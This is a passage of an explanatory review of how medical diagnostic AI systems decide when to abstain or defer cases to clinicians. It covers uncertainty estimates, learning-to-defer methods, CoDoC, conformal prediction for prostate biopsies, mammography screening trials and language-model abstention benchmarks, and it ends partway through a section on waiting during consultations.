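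Mucsányi and colleagues doubt that one pair of uncertainty estimates can serve every purpose, and recommend choosing an estimator for each task. For example, they paired the entropy of an ordinary network's predictions with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image lies from the training images in the network's internal representation. The distance was unrelated to how much human labellers disagreed about an image. Its rank correlation with the entropy was only 0.15, so the two measures were closer to independent than those from any formula that split a single prediction.

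The methods' added complexity did little to improve decisions about when to abstain. Mucsányi and colleagues summarised each method's accuracy across all acceptance rates, and only a few scored higher than an ordinary network. But this measure weighted all errors equally, and in medical diagnosis some errors are worse than others.

### Diabetic eye disease, grade by grade

Toure and Stephens tested ten deferral rules on diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness. They combined 39,970 photographs from three public collections and sorted them into four grades. Grades 0 and 1 count as safe, while grades 2 and 3 are critical because they require treatment. The test set had 7,948 photographs, 1,777 of them critical. The main classifier was a Bayesian network that processed each photograph 30 times.

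Mutual information cannot show whether the network is torn between two safe grades or between a safe grade and a critical one. Toure and Stephens therefore divide it among the grades. If the probability of grade k has mean μ_k and variance σ_k² over the 30 passes, its share is

C_k = σ_k²/(2μ_k).

This comes from a second-order approximation of the entropy around the average prediction. The shares add up to nearly the full mutual information, and on the test photographs, ranking cases by the sum gave almost the same order as ranking them by the exact value (rank correlation 0.998).

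*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), an earlier proposal and the basis for several of the rival rules in the test, uses the variance alone. Variance can never exceed μ_k(1 − μ_k), so it is always small for a grade with a low probability, even when the passes disagree. C_k corrects this by dividing by the mean. If half the passes give a severe grade 2% and half give it 10%, the variance is 0.0016 and C_k is 0.013. If they give a common grade 46% and 54%, the variance is the same but C_k is only 0.0016.

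The main new rule defers the photographs with the highest C_k for either critical grade. A second rule selects photographs whose probability moves back and forth between a safe and a critical grade from pass to pass. The table shows the share of accepted critical cases that the system called safe when it accepted 80% of photographs, for the Bayesian network and for a network with dropout.

| Deferral rule | Bayesian network | Dropout |
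|---|---|---|
| Highest C_k of a critical grade | 30.2% | 39.0% |
| Safe–critical confusion | 33.5% | 31.6% |
| Mutual information | 33.9% | 45.9% |
| Total entropy | 40.1% | 29.4% |
| Variance of the critical grades | 40.9% | 52.7% |
| Highest probability of any grade | 43.9% | 34.0% |

With the Bayesian network, the new rule missed the smallest share, and mutual information did better than total entropy. With dropout, total entropy was best and mutual information was among the worst. Toure and Stephens explain that dropout produced very skewed distributions for the rare grades, which makes the approximation behind C_k inaccurate. In an ensemble of five networks, the confusion rule missed 23.7% and the highest C_k missed 31.4%, but that comparison left out total entropy. How well an epistemic score worked therefore depended at least as much on how the network produced its predictions as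 on the score's formula.

The size of the advantage is also hard to judge from rates alone, because deferral changes the number of photographs they cover. Without deferral, the Bayesian network called 655 of the 1,777 critical photographs safe, or 36.9%. Deferring by total entropy removed 42% of the critical photographs, including many that the network had graded correctly. The rate among the rest was higher, at 40.1%, but the number called safe fell to about 410.

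| Deferral rule | Critical cases accepted | Missed among them |
|---|---|---|
| No deferral | 1,777 | 655 |
| Random fifth of photographs | about 1,420 | about 524 |
| Total entropy | about 1,029 | about 413 |
| Mutual information | 1,183 | about 401 |
| Highest C_k of a critical grade | 1,293 | about 390 |

Under each deferral rule, clinicians receive the same number of photographs, about 1,590. If they grade these correctly, the new rule prevents about 11 more missed cases than mutual information and about 22 more than total entropy. The published margins of error correspond to roughly 17 photographs for each rule. Most of the benefit came from using any sensible measure of uncertainty, and separating out the epistemic part added little at this acceptance rate.

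None of the ten rules uses the most obvious plain probability, the network's estimate that the grade is critical, which Chow's rule with unequal losses would use. The rule in the table's last row for plain probabilities depends only on the most probable grade, so it treats doubt between two safe grades like doubt between a safe and a critical one. Its poor result is therefore not evidence against predicted probabilities in general. In a footnote, Toure and Stephens report another test, in which they merged the grades into "safe" and "critical" and computed ordinary mutual information. Averaged over all acceptance rates, this did as well as the new rule (0.284 against 0.285, where lower is better), so most of the new rule's gain may come from measuring uncertainty about whether a grade is safe or critical.

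### Unfamiliar patients and damaged images

Epistemic scores have a clearer advantage in detecting patients unlike those in the training data. Toure and Stephens trained a Bayesian network to predict death among adults in intensive care from 44 features, then gave it the records of newborns. They set the newborns' age to the adult average so that age would not identify them. A randomly chosen newborn had higher mutual information than a randomly chosen adult 80% of the time, compared with 69% for uncertainty based on the highest predicted probability and 82% for the sum of the C_k shares.

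Even so, the best score ranked about one pair in five in the wrong order, although any hospital could detect the difference from the admission record. Using only the share for death, the critical outcome, lowered the proportion of correctly ranked pairs to 74%, because the shift mostly affected the share for survival. A rule that focuses on dangerous diagnoses can therefore be worse at detecting unfamiliar patients.

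Specialised detectors have limits too. In the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, the Mahalanobis distance was the best at recognising artificially damaged photographs, but the researchers had tuned it on the same types and strength of damage. Its advantage vanished when they made the damage one step stronger.

Mucsányi and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty still identifies errors as images get worse. On ImageNet, the strongest damage reduced accuracy to below 25%, but nearly all the methods still ranked wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones almost as well as before. On CIFAR-10, the ranking deteriorated along with accuracy. They suggest that the variety of images in ImageNet may explain the difference. Medical collections are usually far smaller than ImageNet (the retinal network had 28,018 training photographs), so the CIFAR-10 result may be the better guide for medical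 diagnosis.

Even a good ranking would not be enough. If accuracy falls to 25% and the system still accepts 80 of every 100 images, at least 55 of those 80 answers will be wrong, however well it ranks them. The hospital also has to notice the shift and lower the acceptance rate.

An unfamiliar image does not reliably produce epistemic uncertainty either. Wimmer and colleagues trained networks to distinguish tall rectangles from wide ones and then showed them irregular polygons. With an ensemble, both kinds of uncertainty increased. With a Laplace approximation, which estimates the plausible spread of weights around a single trained network, almost all of the increase was epistemic, and total uncertainty was about five times as high. A system that defers above a fixed epistemic threshold could therefore pass the same unfamiliar image to a clinician or diagnose it alone, depending on which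 method its developers chose.

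## Which cases to hand to a clinician, and what imaging studies found

A hospital gains from deferring a case when the clinician's expected loss, plus the cost of handing the case over, is lower than the model's expected loss. For a patient with recorded features x, the condition is

E[clinician's loss | x] + c(x) < E[model's loss | x],

where c(x) covers the clinician's time and any harm from the delay. Chow's rule is the special case in which the left side is the same for every patient. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, consider the case where all errors are equally harmful and handing over costs nothing. They prove that the best rule then defers whenever the clinician is at least as likely to be right as the best possible model.

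The model's uncertainty affects only the right side of the condition. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) imagine a program that often misses melanomas without pigment, working with a doctor who misses them even more often. Suppose an error has a loss of 1, a handover has a loss of 0.02, and two patients have the following risks of error.

| Patient | Model's expected loss | Doctor's expected loss | Doctor plus handover | Better choice |
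|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion without pigment | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.47 | Model answers |
| Pigmented lesion | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.03 | Defer |

High uncertainty is neither sufficient nor necessary for deferring to the doctor. The system should keep the first lesion despite its high uncertainty, because the doctor would do worse on it. It should defer the second despite its lower uncertainty, because the doctor would do better, perhaps after asking how the lesion has changed. A system that deferred whenever its risk of error exceeded 20% would get both choices wrong, with a total expected loss of 0.55 instead of 0.43. This is true whether the 40% is aleatoric or epistemic.

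When errors are not equally harmful, whether to defer depends on which errors the clinician makes. For example, suppose a patient with chest pain has a 40% probability of heart disease. A missed case again has a loss of 20 and a false alarm a loss of 1, and handing the case over adds 0.1. The model's best answer is to diagnose the disease, which has an expected loss of 0.6. A cardiologist who misses 1% of ill patients and raises false alarms for 20% of healthy ones has an expected loss of 0.4 × 0.01 × 20 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.2, so deferring has a total expected loss of 0.3. If the cardiologist misses 10% of ill patients, that total rises to 1.02, and the hospital would do better to act on the model's diagnosis.

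Clinicians make errors often enough to matter in practice. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* cites figures from Norway, where two radiologists read every screening mammogram. For 23% of the cancers that screening found, only one of the two had marked the cancer. When reviewers who knew the outcome looked back at old images, they classified 20% to 30% of cancers as missed.

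### A threshold on uncertainty

The simplest design defers a case to a clinician when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Developers can choose a threshold that gives the accuracy or acceptance rate they want, using only the model's scores and the confirmed diagnoses for a set of past cases. They don't need records of what clinicians decided.

For the same reason, the rule does not depend on the clinician, so the system defers the same lesions to a skin cancer specialist as to a trainee. Madras and colleagues show that training a model to reject cases at a fixed penalty is equivalent to training it to defer if the clinician's loss is the same on every case. If that loss varies, the threshold may be wrong for some patients.

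### Training the classifier and the deferral rule together

Madras and colleagues instead train the model on the loss of the whole system. For each training patient, this is the model's loss if the model answers and the clinician's loss if the model defers. Training adjusts both the model's diagnoses and the choice of who answers.

The researchers tested this on insurance records, predicting whether patients had other illnesses that affect their chance of dying in the next several years. The simulated clinician was a second classifier that also received the patient's main group of conditions. It was wrong for 16% of patients, compared with 21% for an ordinary model. In one version of the test, they reversed the simulated clinician's answers for men 30% of the time, and the trained system then deferred more of the women and fewer of the men to it. In the same test on criminal records, the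 simulated decision-maker was unreliable for younger defendants and less accurate overall than the model. The best combinations of the two were still more accurate than either alone.

Mozannar and Sontag simplify the training by treating "defer" as one more possible answer. A network for two diagnoses gets three outputs, q₁, q₂ and q_defer, which add up to 1. If y is the true diagnosis and m the clinician's, the training loss for a patient is

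−log q_y − 1[m = y] · log q_defer,

where 1[m = y] is 1 if the clinician was right and 0 otherwise. Training therefore raises q_defer on the kinds of patients whom the clinician diagnoses correctly. Let η_k be the true probability of diagnosis k and a the probability that the clinician is right. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the outputs settle at

q_k = η_k/(1 + a) and q_defer = a/(1 + a).

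The outputs have the same denominator, so "defer" has the largest output exactly when a is greater than every η_k. For the lesion without pigment, the outputs are 0.39 and 0.26 for the two diagnoses and 0.35 for deferring, so the model gives a diagnosis. For the pigmented lesion, they are 0.46, 0.04 and 0.50, so it defers.

Developers could reach the same rule by training two separate models, one to diagnose patients and one to predict when the clinician is right, and comparing their confidence. Joint training helps when the model is too simple or the data too few to learn everything, because the model can concentrate on the cases the clinician gets wrong. In 200 trials with artificial data and a deliberately simple model, joint training was 6.4 percentage points more accurate than separate training. On small everyday photographs with simulated experts, joint training on 2,000 images reached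 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for separate training. The gap was smaller on a larger collection of tweets, at 92.9% against 92.4%.

Part of the gain from joint training can come from handing more cases to the human. In one of these tests, Mozannar and Sontag simulated an average person from real people's labels for the photographs. Joint training raised the accuracy of the combined system from 95.1% to 96.3%, but people would have had to label 48% of the images, compared with 21% when the models were trained separately. The test did not penalize handing images over, and a hospital might not think an extra 1.2 points of accuracy justifies more than doubling the human work.

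Joint training needs a clinician's decision and a confirmed diagnosis for each case, and few hospitals have both in large numbers. Mozannar and Sontag suggest predicting the clinician's errors from a smaller set of cases and using the predictions to fill in the rest. All of their experts were simulated, including those for chest X-rays.

A new clinician is a bigger problem for this design than for a threshold. The best results with artificial data came from a version that learned diagnoses only from the cases the expert got wrong. If that expert left, the model would never have learned the cases the expert used to handle, and developers would have to retrain it. Madras and colleagues propose training on decisions from many people, since people tend to make similar mistakes, but they did not test this on real clinicians. Researchers are still studying how to defer to experts who differ or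 change, for instance in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026).

Combining a model with a clinician can also affect some groups of patients more than others. In the test on tweets, the classifier wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than other tweets, by a margin of 0.23. The simulated expert's margin was 0.03. When a rule gave each tweet to whichever of the two was more confident, the margin rose to 0.45. A hospital therefore has to measure the combined system's error rates for each group, because it cannot infer them from the separate error rates of the model and the clinician.

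### Fitting a rule to a finished model

Hospitals usually buy a diagnostic model in a fixed version that regulation or the manufacturer's rights prevent them from retraining. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system developed mainly at Google and DeepMind. CoDoC avoids retraining by fitting a separate rule to the model's scores for when to defer to a clinician. To fit the rule, developers need the model's risk score, the clinician's decision and the confirmed diagnosis for each case in a tuning set.

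They also choose a weight λ between 0 and 1. The rule maximises λ times the sensitivity (the share of ill patients the system detects) plus 1 − λ times the specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). Suppose the model alone would recall every woman whose mammogram scores above θ for further tests. Below θ, deferring can help only by finding cancers that the model would miss, and it can do harm only by adding false alarms. At a score z below θ, the best rule therefore defers if

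λ · f(z, recall | cancer) > (1 − λ) · f(z, recall | no cancer),

where f(z, recall | cancer) is the density, among women with cancer, of those who have the score z and whom the clinician recalls. Above θ, deferring can remove false alarms but also lose cancers, so the rule defers if

(1 − λ) · f(z, no recall | no cancer) > λ · f(z, no recall | cancer).

Suppose a band of scores just below θ contains 10% of all cancers and 5% of all healthy women, and that clinicians recalled 60% of these cancers and 20% of these healthy women. Deferring the whole band would raise sensitivity by 6 percentage points and lower specificity by 1. This is worthwhile if λ is 0.5, because 0.5 × 6 is more than 0.5 × 1, but not if λ is 0.1, because 0.1 × 6 is less than 0.9 × 1.

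Cancers are rare in screening, so a tuning set may contain only a few at any score. Dvijotham and colleagues smooth the four distributions before comparing them. Smoothing gave nearly the same results as trying pairs of thresholds when tuning sets were large, and better results when they had fewer than about 1,000 cases.

When the clinicians change, the hospital can refit the deferral rule to their decisions without changing the diagnostic model, though it may not always need to. Dvijotham and colleagues tested the rule on individual British radiologists whose decisions they had not used to fit it, and deferral had higher sensitivity or specificity than every one of them. On average, sensitivity rose by 5.4 percentage points and specificity by 0.9.

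CoDoC's rule depends only on the risk score, which is a weakness. It treats pigmented and unpigmented lesions with the same score alike, even if the doctor is good at diagnosing one and poor at the other. It can adapt to a group of patients only if their scores differ from other people's, as happened with women over 70. The model raised many more false alarms in this group than the radiologists did, and CoDoC deferred more of these women's cases without being given their age. That recovered much of the lost specificity, but the radiologists alone still did better.

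### What decided deferral in the imaging studies

The table lists the main imaging results and the score that determined which cases clinicians read. None of these results relied on a separate estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The first four come from simulations, in which researchers used stored cases to work out what would have happened had the system been in use. Only the last two come from live care, where radiologists read every examination.

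| Cases | Score used | Evidence | Share read by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate biopsies, Sweden, 2022 | Predicted probability, through conformal prediction | Stored biopsies | 22% |
| Mammograms, UK, CoDoC, 2022 | Risk score | Stored readings | About a third |
| Mammograms, Germany, 2022 | Risk score | Stored readings | 37% |
| Mammograms, Netherlands, 2025 | Total uncertainty | Stored readings | 62% |
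| Mammograms, Germany, PRAIM, 2025 | Risk score | Live care | All |
| Mammograms, Sweden, MASAI, 2025 | Risk score | Live care, randomised | All |

### CoDoC in breast and tuberculosis screening

The largest test of CoDoC used mammograms of 25,856 women screened at two English centres between 2012 and 2015. Doctors diagnosed breast cancer in 414 of them within 39 months. Many of those cancers appeared long after the mammogram, which is one reason all the sensitivities are low. In British screening, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a further opinion may settle disagreements. The counts in the table are approximate, calculated from the published percentages.

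| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 269 | 1,550 |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% | 280 | 990 |
| CoDoC with double reading, tuned for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% | 283 | 790 |
| CoDoC with double reading, tuned for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% | 294 | 1,250 |
| CoDoC with one reader, tuned for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% | 267 | 890 |

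The most impressive result is in the third row, where CoDoC found as many cancers as double reading and raised about a fifth fewer false alarms, although the figure in the abstract is a quarter. Readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The AI alone was less accurate than double reading, but it improved the result because CoDoC used its answer only at scores where it did better than the radiologists.

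Dvijotham and colleagues' description of the other two versions obscures a trade-off between missed cancers and false alarms. Tuned for sensitivity, CoDoC found about 14 more cancers than double reading but raised about 250 more false alarms. They report its specificity as "non-inferior", using a margin of 0.05. If that means five percentage points, CoDoC could more than double the false alarms and still count as non-inferior. They also describe the version with one reader as more accurate than double reading and as needing only 15% of a single reader's work. It raised about 100 fewer false alarms but missed about 13 more cancers.

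CoDoC also did well with a different AI system on 7,074 examinations from New York, where one radiologist reads each mammogram. CoDoC raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9% and halved the number of readings, with no loss of sensitivity. But the test set contained only about 30 cancers, so missing one more would have lowered sensitivity by over three percentage points.

The tuberculosis results show that deferring cases to clinicians doesn't help every AI system. Dvijotham and colleagues used chest X-rays of 23,954 people in Dhaka, half of them as test cases. Five commercial AI systems and a group of three radiologists had judged who needed a laboratory test for tuberculosis. For three of the AI systems, deferring some X-rays to the radiologists raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points without a significant loss of sensitivity. The other two gained nothing. To check whether a better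 rule would help, the researchers allowed up to ten separate ranges of scores for deferral and fitted the rule directly to the test cases. Even with this unfair advantage, the rule barely improved on the AI alone. The two systems presumably had uncertain cases too, but there was no range of scores in which deferring to the radiologists would have helped much.

### Prostate biopsies

Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) used prediction sets to choose which prostate biopsies a pathologist should read (*Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*). They trained neural networks on 6,951 biopsies from a Swedish screening trial, calibrated the sets on 837 others and tested them on 794 from the same laboratory and scanners. The system referred a biopsy to a pathologist when its prediction set contained both "benign" and "cancer".

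Without deferral, the AI made 14 errors on the 794 biopsies, including 10 missed cancers. With prediction sets at the 99.9% confidence level, it deferred 175 biopsies (22%) and made one error on the rest, a missed cancer.

The calibration set was too small, however, to support a 99.9% guarantee. Olsson and colleagues calibrated each diagnosis separately, using 471 benign biopsies and 366 with cancer. A valid p-value for cancer therefore cannot fall below 1/367, or 0.27%, which is too high to rule out cancer at the 99.9% level for any biopsy. Ruling out either diagnosis at that level requires at least 999 calibration biopsies of each kind. The system still gave single diagnoses, apparently because its p-value calculation did not count the new biopsy. It missed one of 354 cancers in the test, or 0.28%, which is close to the 0.27% limit.

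With only two diagnoses and a nonconformity score based on the predicted probability, a prediction set contains both diagnoses exactly when the predicted probability of cancer lies between two cut-offs. The system therefore deferred cases to a clinician based on predicted risk, and conformal prediction set the cut-offs.

Olsson and colleagues estimated that the combination would raise the AUC from 99.7% to 99.9%, but they assumed expert accuracy on the deferred biopsies and did not measure it. This assumption is more doubtful for grading cancers, where experts often disagree. At the 80% level, the system deferred 45% of the 354 cancers and still gave the wrong grade to 18%. In a separate collection of 87 biopsies graded by 23 specialists, prediction sets at this level contained 83% of the specialists' individual votes. Sets with more than one grade typically had two. The grade that a biopsy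 with such a set receives after deferral may depend on which pathologist reads it.

### Unfamiliar scanners and rare tissue

To isolate the effect of the scanner, Olsson and colleagues used 449 slides scanned on two machines. They trained the AI only on images from one machine. Errors stayed within the chosen limits on new images from that machine, but exceeded them at every confidence level on images of the same slides from the other machine. Errors also exceeded the limits on 330 slides from another Stockholm laboratory and 1,220 from Stavanger, Norway.

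A statistical test on the system's output could detect these changes with 49 biopsies for the new scanner, 10 for the other Stockholm laboratory and 12 for Stavanger. A hospital installing the system can therefore run a small batch first and recalibrate if the test gives a warning. But the test examines the batch as a whole, so it does not show which biopsies the system got wrong.

Rare tissue is a harder problem because it appears one patient at a time. Olsson and colleagues collected 179 biopsies with unusual cancers or with harmless changes that look like cancer. The AI alone was wrong on 44 of them (25%). With prediction sets, it deferred 143 (80%) and made three errors. Of the 71 unusual cancers, it answered 33 correctly, deferred 37 and missed one. It answered none of the 108 harmless lookalikes correctly, deferring 106 and calling two cancer.

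None of the 179 biopsies produced an empty set, which Olsson and colleagues describe as the typical result for a case unlike the training data. The system deferred these biopsies because the predicted probabilities were not extreme enough, the same reason it would defer an ordinary ambiguous biopsy. A pathologist who received one would not know whether it was ambiguous or unlike the training data. Pathologists also find these types of tissue difficult, so how many of the 41 avoided errors would become correct diagnoses depends on who reads the biopsies.

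### Mammography systems that answer only confident cases

The best-known early test in mammography was a German study by Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. An AI system classified examinations when its score was clearly low or clearly high and deferred the rest to a radiologist. The researchers chose the score thresholds using stored readings. On data from two screening centres that had not contributed to training, the AI alone was less accurate than the average radiologist. When the AI classified 63% of examinations and radiologists' original readings decided the rest, sensitivity was 2.6 percentage points higher than for radiologists alone, and specificity was 1.0 point higher. Dvijotham and colleagues point out that the study covered only one disease, one AI system and one way of organising screening, so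 they tested CoDoC more widely.

The Dutch study *AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident* (Verboom, Kroes and colleagues, 2025) explicitly used a measure of uncertainty. It applied a commercial AI system to 41,469 stored examinations of 15,522 women. Screening had found 332 cancers in these women, and another 34 had appeared between screening rounds, according to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*. The system estimated a probability of malignancy and an uncertainty for each examination. If it was certain, it alone decided whether to clear or recall the woman. If not, two radiologists read the examination as usual.

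Radiologists still had to read 61.9% of the examinations. *AI-Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* reports that cancer detection and recall were comparable to those of standard double reading. Healthcare in Europe describes one cancer found by screening, in a 52-year-old woman, that the AI would have missed. The programme had recalled her after her two radiologists' readings went to arbitration.

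The uncertainty score was the entropy of the average probability of malignancy in the most suspicious region, so it measured total uncertainty. With two outcomes, this entropy depends only on how far the average probability is from 50%. Deferring cases on this score is therefore equivalent to deferring cases whose risk score falls between two thresholds, as in the German study.

Treating 50% as the point of greatest uncertainty also needs care in screening, where most women whom radiologists recall turn out not to have cancer. If the probabilities were calibrated, a woman with a 3% risk would have a low entropy of 0.19 bits, even though the choice between recalling and clearing her may be close. Whether this caused problems depends on how the system's scores relate to actual risk.

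We can learn little about deferred cases from simulations like these. The researchers gave each deferred examination the result that radiologists had reached years earlier, so the simulated system could differ from ordinary screening only on the examinations the AI did not defer, about 15,800 in the Dutch study. The radiologists had read the deferred mammograms among all the others, and they may read such mammograms differently when they know an AI has deferred them. Deferred examinations may also take longer to read than the rest, so reading 38% fewer examinations may save less than 38% of the time.

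The numbers also depend on the screening programme. Verboom told the managed-care journal AJMC (2025) that the numbers would probably not carry over directly to the United States, where a single radiologist reads most mammograms. There, each deferred examination needs one reading instead of two, but the result is less accurate.

### Live screening in Germany and Sweden

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports PRAIM, an observational study of routine screening in Germany that compared women whose radiologists used AI with women whose radiologists did not. The study covered 463,094 women, 260,739 of them in the AI group, and involved 119 radiologists at 12 sites. The software marked examinations with low risk scores as normal. If a radiologist was about to clear an examination with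 a very high score, the software prompted the radiologist to look again.

Radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, a difference of 17.6% after adjustment. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it. The radiologists chose when to use the software, so even the adjusted difference may partly reflect which examinations they read with it.

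The Swedish MASAI trial avoided this problem by randomly assigning more than 105,000 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, one radiologist read most examinations, and two read those with the highest risk scores. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported in 2025 that AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading, and reduced the number of readings by 44%. To measure missed cancers, the 2026 follow-up counted women who developed cancer between screening rounds, and found 1.55 per 1,000 in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial had set out to show only that AI-supported screening was not worse.

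Both studies support using AI to direct radiologists' attention, but neither tested a system that decides some cases alone. A radiologist read every mammogram, so the acceptance rate was zero. The Swedish trial also gave the most attention to the highest-risk examinations rather than those with the least certain AI predictions. An examination that almost certainly showed cancer received two readings, although an uncertainty threshold would have let the AI decide it.

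So these results cannot confirm the simulated savings from letting AI clear women on its own. Verboom hopes that some women will eventually not need a radiologist to look at their mammograms. But according to the Radiological Society of North America's news report *AI Improves Mammogram Interpretation*, she thinks screening is not ready for this and would like a prospective trial to measure how much reading time the hybrid strategy saves.

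## Abstention by language models asked for a diagnosis

The mammography and biopsy systems choose from a short, fixed list of answers. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes its diagnosis as text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can name any disease, and can name the same disease in several ways. Suppose a model gives a probability of 40% to the text "acid reflux", 30% to "heart attack" and 30% to "myocardial infarction". The most probable text is "acid reflux", but the other two mean the same thing, so the most probable diagnosis is a heart attack, at 60%. Tang and Chen (2026) point out in *OmniMed-Jev* that a language model's probabilities are for the next token, and that getting from these to a medical decision takes an extra step.

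Developers often cannot take that step, because many companies sell access to a model without revealing its token probabilities. The model may also have to respond before the evidence is complete. A fixed classifier receives all its features at once, but in a consultation the facts arrive one by one, so a model can also wait or ask a question. Researchers have studied these problems mostly with exam questions, stored records and simulated conversations, and rarely with patients in care.

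### Four ways to estimate confidence

Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, compared 27 methods of estimating confidence on 583 cases. They revealed each patient's information in stages, from 1% to 100%, and had a model name a diagnosis at each stage. They used Llama-3.1, whose output probabilities are available, and GPT-4.1, on which they could test only the 11 methods that work from the text alone.

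**Token probabilities.** The simplest confidence measure averages the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. In one case, Llama-3.1 wrongly diagnosed "Anticholinergic Toxicity", which it writes as five tokens. It was very uncertain about the first, "Ant", but nearly certain of the rest once it had written that, so the average was 75.4%. If the first token has a probability of 10% and the other four have 95% each, the average is 78%, although the probability of the whole name is only 8%. Using that probability instead would penalise diseases with long names or many synonyms.

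**Agreement across samples.** Developers can ask a model the same question several times, with some randomness in its answers, and group the answers that mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, the entropy of the groups' shares of the answers, measures how much the answers differ. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) explains that with five samples it ranges from 0 bits when all agree to 2.32 bits when all differ. Three answers of "heart attack" and two of "reflux" give 0.97 bits. Developers can use this method even when they can't see the model's probabilities, but agreement shows only what the model tends to write. Ren and colleagues give the example of a patient who reports only a fever, which could be flu, a cold or pneumonia. A model with too much flu in its training data may answer "flu" every time.

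**Stated confidence.** A developer can also ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. As GPT-4.1 received more information, its average stated confidence rose almost in step with its accuracy, with correlations of at least 0.98 on all three collections of cases. But each correlation was calculated from only six averages, one for each amount of information, so it does not show whether confidence was lower for the patients the model misdiagnosed. When this was tested directly, stated confidence did better than the other signals on two collections of consultations but did poorly on exam cases.

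The best signal for abstention can also depend on the model. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) reports tests on images of bowel tissue. One model's stated confidence separated right from wrong answers slightly better than its token probability did, with an AUC of 0.709 against 0.690 on patients from another source. For another model, the token probability was better, and the stated confidence was no better than choosing cases at random.

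ASPIRE trains one add-on to a language model to make the diagnosis and a second to estimate whether that diagnosis is right. The second add-on must be trained on cases with confirmed diagnoses. A test on medical conversations, described below, shows that its estimates can be a poor guide to when the model should answer.

Tang and Chen change the output instead. Their program receives a list of possible answers, scores each one and returns probabilities that add up to 1. On three of four types of task, its calibration error was 9 to 126 times smaller than that of a text-generating model built on the same base, with similar accuracy. The program also had more detailed training labels, so the output format may not explain the whole gain. It cannot give open-ended answers, so a disease missing from the list receives no probability.

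### Exam questions with a key fact removed

A model whose confidence reflects the evidence should become less confident when an essential fact is missing. To test this, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) built MedAbstain, described in *Knowing When to Abstain*. They took multiple-choice questions from American licensing exams and from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical questions, and prepared four versions of each: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one from which GPT-4.1-mini had removed key details, and one with both changes. They measured uncertainty by the size of conformal prediction sets with a coverage target of 90%.

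Across a range of models, adding the option to abstain enlarged the sets much more than removing the key details did. Some of that increase may be an artefact, since the extra option can itself be added to a set. The small effect of the missing details is more worrying. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning hardly changed how often the models abstained, and switching on the "thinking" mode of Qwen models made them abstain slightly less.

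Human reviewers then judged a sample of the questions with missing details. They considered abstaining appropriate for 77.6% of them, but the models abstained on only 13.2% of those. When a model abstained, the reviewers agreed 71.4% of the time. Machcha and colleagues conclude that models rarely abstain unnecessarily. However, a model that abstained at random would have been right about 77.6% of the time, so these abstentions were no better than chance. The percentages fit a sample of 49 questions, of which 38 called for abstaining. The models would then have abstained seven times, five of them justifiably. Seven abstentions are too few to measure how well the models judge when to abstain, but the sample is enough to show that they usually answered when they should have abstained.

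GPT-4.1, one of the models tested, dates from April 2025, and newer models may do better. MedAbstain cannot easily show whether they do, because its uncertainty measure needs token probabilities. Machcha and colleagues had to leave out OpenAI's reasoning models for that reason.

### Incomplete records in emergency triage

A system can measure what information is missing, rather than rely on the gaps to lower its confidence. *CRS-Triage* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does this when assigning emergency patients to one of five levels of urgency. The program is a fixed classifier, not a chatbot, but it uses a small language model to process the patient's main complaint and a separate network to process vital signs and other recorded data.

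The confidence score combines the share of data fields filled in, weighted by their usual importance; the length and clarity of the text; the agreement between the predictions from the text and from the data; and the gap in probability between the two most likely urgency levels. Training penalises under-triage (rating a patient as less urgent than they are) three times as heavily as over-triage.

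The researchers tested the program on a fifth of the patients in MIMIC-IV-ED, an American database of 418,100 emergency visits. It under-triaged 9.6% of visits when it answered all of them and 4.7% when it answered only the 80% it was most confident about. For every 1,000 patients, that is about 96 under-triaged when it answered all of them and 38 when it answered 800, so more than half of the errors were among the 200 it deferred. Most of this benefit did not depend on measuring missing data, since a rival rule that instead deferred the patients with the highest expected penalty left about 41 under-triaged.

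Qiang and colleagues also hid half of the recorded fields, which necessarily lowered the data-quality score because the program computes it from the number of fields filled in. The final confidence score combines data quality with everything else, so a nurse who receives a deferred case could not tell from the final score alone whether to measure the patient's blood pressure or call a doctor.

### Waiting during a consultation

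Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (2026), in *DoC*, trained a model to follow a conversation between a patient and clinicians and decide after every two utterances whether to name a diagnosis or wait. They call waiting "deferring", but the model does not pass the case to anyone, and it cannot ask questions.

The conversations had no labels showing when each diagnosis became clear, so the researchers estimated this. They had a model give eight diagnoses at each point in a conversation, then found the earliest point after the opening exchanges from which at least six of the eight were always correct. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to wait until that point before giving a diagnosis. Further training rewarded it for answering early, getting its first diagnosis right and staying right afterwards.

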